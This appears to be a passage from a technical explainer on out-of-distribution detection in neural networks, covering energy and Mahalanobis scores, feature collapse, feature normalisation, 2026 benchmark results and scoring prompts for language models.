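The meaning is clearer if training includes examples of novel inputs. Liu and colleagues also trained networks to keep the energy of normal images below a level m_in and that of a large collection of other images above m_out, which cut the missed novelty rate on CIFAR-10 to 3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal energy under this training is

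E(x) = m_out − (m_out − m_in) · P(normal|x).

The energy then reflects the density ratio between normal inputs and the chosen outliers, as P(known|x) does in Smyth's rule. Both depend on a guess about what novel inputs look like, which may be wrong.

### Separate scores for novelty and ambiguity

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, assign a separate score to each kind of refusal. The summed density q(z), with one covariance matrix per class, measures novelty. The entropy of the softmax probabilities,

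H(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x),

measures ambiguity. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely.

If the density is below its threshold, the system refuses the input as novel and ignores the class probabilities. Otherwise it answers when the entropy is low and refuses the input as ambiguous when the entropy is high. In the two-feature example, the system refuses both (0, 0) and (6, 0) as novel, even though (0, 0) has high entropy and (6, 0) has almost none.

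The fitted Gaussians could also supply class probabilities through Bayes' theorem. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against this because the mixture that best describes the features generally does not give the best class probabilities. On artificial data with 4% of the labels wrong, the class probabilities from the Gaussians showed no ambiguity at a point whose label was doubtful.

To test the two scores, they added ambiguous digits, which could each pass for more than one number, to MNIST and used pictures of clothing as novel inputs. The entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but on clothing it could take any value, and it varied between networks trained on the same data. The density separated clothing from digits but not clear digits from ambiguous ones.

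On CIFAR-10, the density had an AUROC of 0.979 against house numbers and 0.913 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.944 and 0.894 for the entropy. Averaging five networks did about as well as the density (0.977 and 0.921) but took five times the computation. All the methods did poorly on ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar objects selected because they fool classifiers. The density scored 0.594 and the entropy 0.507 with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

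Distinguishing the two kinds of refusal also helps when people label refused inputs for further training. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and a pool that held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. The network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels when they chose the digits with the lowest density for labelling, but its accuracy never rose much above 50% when they chose those with the highest entropy.

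A designer using such a method has to check which score the software applies. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, computes both scores but does not combine them. Its routine for withholding doubtful answers uses only the entropy by default, so it would answer a novel input whenever the class probabilities strongly favored one class.

### When a network discards what is new

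The main weakness of all these scores is *feature collapse*, in which the network maps novel inputs onto the features of familiar ones. Training rewards a network for telling the known classes apart, so the network can discard any information that doesn't help with that.

In the two-feature example, the horizontal feature alone is enough to separate the classes. With both features, an input at (3, 50) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 625. If the network drops the vertical feature, that distance falls to zero. The input then has the same features as a typical member of its class, so no density estimate on those features, however accurate, can tell the two apart.

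*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested on dogs. Separating cats from vehicles does not require the features that separate cats from dogs, and the network gave the dogs features similar to those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

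One family of cures forces the network to preserve distances. For some positive constants K_L and K_U, any two inputs must satisfy

K_L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The left-hand inequality keeps different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the right-hand one keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both with *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, and *spectral normalisation*, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. If a layer computes x + g(x) and g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, the layer's outputs are between 1 − c and 1 + c times as far apart as its inputs. This guarantee weakens with depth. For ten such layers with c = 0.5, it allows distances to shrink to about a thousandth or grow about 58-fold.

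Real networks meet the constraint only loosely. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales features during training, stretched some of them by a factor of up to about 12. The paper extends spectral normalisation to that step. Even so, any continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features must give some different images the same features.

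Distance between images is also hard to define, a difficulty that *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) raises for high-dimensional data in general. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change thousands of pixel values without changing what it shows, so features that preserve pixel distances may not reflect how much the content of two images differs.

The evidence for this cure is mixed. In the experiment with ambiguous digits, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older designs without residual connections and separated in a network with both safeguards. On ImageNet-O, the feature density of one of the older designs scored 0.517. But *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the benefit to the residual connections, which most modern image networks already have. It found that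 the constraints improved detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made no significant difference on more complex ones. It also found that they made networks less accurate on altered inputs. Another proposed cure, training the network so that its input can be reconstructed from its features, did not prevent collapse.

Earlier layers may keep information that the last layers discard, so some detectors combine distances from several layers. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) shows that the best depth varies considerably between domains. Designers often fit the layer weights to examples of novel inputs, which makes the detector sensitive to the choice of examples.

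A network pre-trained on a larger and more varied collection tends to learn more features, but *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) warns that adjusting all the weights for a new task can distort those features. Whatever the features, attackers who know how a detector works can often defeat it, a problem examined in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022).

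### Why feature length matters

The Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and badly on others, and the classifier's accuracy does not predict which. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a collection of novel images whose makers had removed any that belonged to ImageNet classes. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis distance missed 58% of the novel images on the network with 87.1% accuracy and 31% on the one with 84.5% accuracy.

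They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features were Gaussian, almost all of them would lie in a thin shell, as in the typical-set example, so their lengths would hardly vary within a class. The lengths were roughly as expected in the second network, but in the first they varied widely and had heavy tails. Inputs with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances in that network, whether or not they were novel. Images of a single colour activate a network only weakly, so they pass as normal, much as they got the highest densities from generative models.

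The remedy is to replace z with z/‖z‖ before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. On NINCO, this reduced the first network's missed novelty rate from 58% to 31%. That network had also missed more than 10% of the images in 10 of 17 sets of artificial images, such as noise, but after normalisation it did so in none of them.

Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 ImageNet networks and five collections of novel images. The averages, with 5% of normal images refused, were as follows:

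| Score | Average missed novelty rate |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Largest class probability | 52.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, normalised | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised | 34.9% |

The relative distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the training features of all classes together. This turns the score into the logarithm of a density ratio, with that Gaussian as the background density.

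Normalisation improved the plain Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions already had well-behaved feature lengths. The nearest-neighbour score also uses normalised features, so its poorer result suggests that the Gaussian assumption does little harm once the lengths are equal. However, normalisation prevents the detector from flagging inputs whose features are unusual only in length.

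The best network missed 17.7% of novel images, but the average is still far from reliable.

### Benchmark results in 2026

Many of these comparisons follow *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard set of tests that separates *near* novelties, which resemble the training classes, from *far* ones. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the similar photographs in CIFAR-100 are near novelties. Most earlier tests used far novelties, which are easier to detect.

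In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) add the variance of an input's squared distances to the class means to the normalised Mahalanobis distance. A normal input is usually close to one class mean and far from the others, while a novel input tends to be fairly far from all of them. With three classes, a normal input with squared distances of 2, 40 and 40 has a variance of 321, and a novel input with squared distances of 30, 40 and 40 has a variance of 22. Adding the variance improved on earlier Mahalanobis methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and gave the best average ImageNet result over three network designs. Their explanation assumes that the class means are all equally far apart. This is impossible for 1,000 classes in a network with 768 features, and the variance separates normal and novel inputs less well in that case.

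Recent gains on ImageNet are small. With a common transformer network, the new method in *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) missed 41.0% of novel images, while the relative Mahalanobis distance missed 43.4% and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed 44.4%.

How the classifier was trained can matter as much as the choice of score. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different methods. Average detection performance improved with accuracy up to that of the standard version, 76%, and then declined slightly. Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, compress the features and bring normal and novel inputs closer together. This reduced the performance of detectors that rely on the network's outputs more than that of detectors that use the geometry of the features.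 No detector was best on every version, so a designer who retrains a classifier has to test the detector again.

The best detector also depends on the subject of the images. *SABRE* (2026) compared detectors on five pre-trained networks. On everyday photographs, the best were the energy score and a method that matches images to verbal descriptions of the classes. On images of human tissue, these two fell to chance or below, while density scores remained informative. A network pre-trained on biomedical images improved every detector on tissue but did not change this pattern.

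### Unusual features and novel inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects to the whole approach. A feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, but the designer wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. If the features lack the information needed to tell the distributions apart, a better score cannot recover it.

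The researchers measured the gap by training a linear classifier to separate the features of normal and novel images, using labelled examples of both. No real detector has labelled novel images to learn from, yet the classifier still made errors on the harder collections. Its AUROC was below 0.95 even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. The researchers call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a curved boundary might separate some features that a flat one cannot.

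Detection also suffers when features vary for irrelevant reasons. When the researchers kept only the directions that best separated a given collection of novel images from ImageNet, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others, so a designer who does not know what kind of novelty to expect cannot choose the right directions beforehand.

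Adding examples of novel inputs to the training data did not solve the problem either. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. In another experiment, training a network to be uncertain about a varied set of outliers improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

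The objection is strongest for new classes. The classifier and the detector use the same features, so when an unfamiliar object has the features of a cat, the classifier confidently labels it "cat" and the detector gives it a normal novelty score. The benchmark results give more reason to trust the detector when the camera is faulty or the type of image is different, since these changes may disturb many features at once. In these cases the designer also has to decide whether the classifier should refuse at all, because a good classifier may still label a slightly noisy image correctly.

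### Language models

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to a whole text much as PixelCNN does to an image, by predicting each token from those before it. Refusing low-probability prompts fails for much the same reasons as a density threshold on raw images.

Suppose a bank's assistant should answer only questions about accounts, and it refuses any prompt to which its language model assigns a low probability. Every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long prompts tend to score lower than short ones. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens corrects for length but not for how predictable the text is. A genuine question that includes a random ten-digit reference number is about ten billion times less probable than it would be if the model could predict the digits. A famous poem has nothing to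 do with banking, but the model may predict nearly every word of it, so the poem could pass the threshold.

As with images, a density ratio would remove some of this effect. The ratio would divide the prompt's probability under a model trained on banking questions by its probability under a general model, which would largely cancel the contributions of the reference number and the poem.

A designer can instead use the model's *hidden states*, the features that its inner layers compute for each token. The designer can average these over each prompt in a sample of suitable prompts, fit a Gaussian to the averages, and withhold an answer when a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance is above a calibrated threshold. The sample has to come from the assistant's intended use, because a general model's training text covers almost every subject. Averaging can hide a brief change of subject, because 20 unrelated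 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt have only 2% of the weight.

Such a distance measures how closely a prompt resembles the sample, not whether the model can answer it. A general model may correctly answer a cooking question that the bank wants refused, and get a question about an ordinary account wrong.

Scores from the output layer carry over to text classifiers directly. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) applies the energy score to a program that sorts users' requests into a fixed list of intentions and should recognise requests outside the list. It offers a proof that energy is better than the largest class probability, based on the identity

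log max P(c|x) = max f_c(x) + E(x).

The identity shows that the class probability does not depend on the overall level of the logits, but the energy does. That level may help identify unfamiliar requests, but this depends on the trained network and has to be tested experimentally.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a poor result for BART, a language model that had been trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96% accurate on familiar text. When the threshold was set to refuse 5% of familiar inputs, scores based on the model's uncertainty missed more than 95% of the inputs from one unfamiliar collection, SNLI, and more than 92% of those from another, QNLI. Refusing 5% of all inputs at random would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

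The first result may do little harm, because SNLI has the same three-way task with sentences about photographs, and BART may label much of it correctly. QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may or may not contain the answer, so the three labels do not properly fit. Distances between hidden states, which the experiment did not test, might do better, but only if training for the three-way task preserved the differences between these kinds of text.
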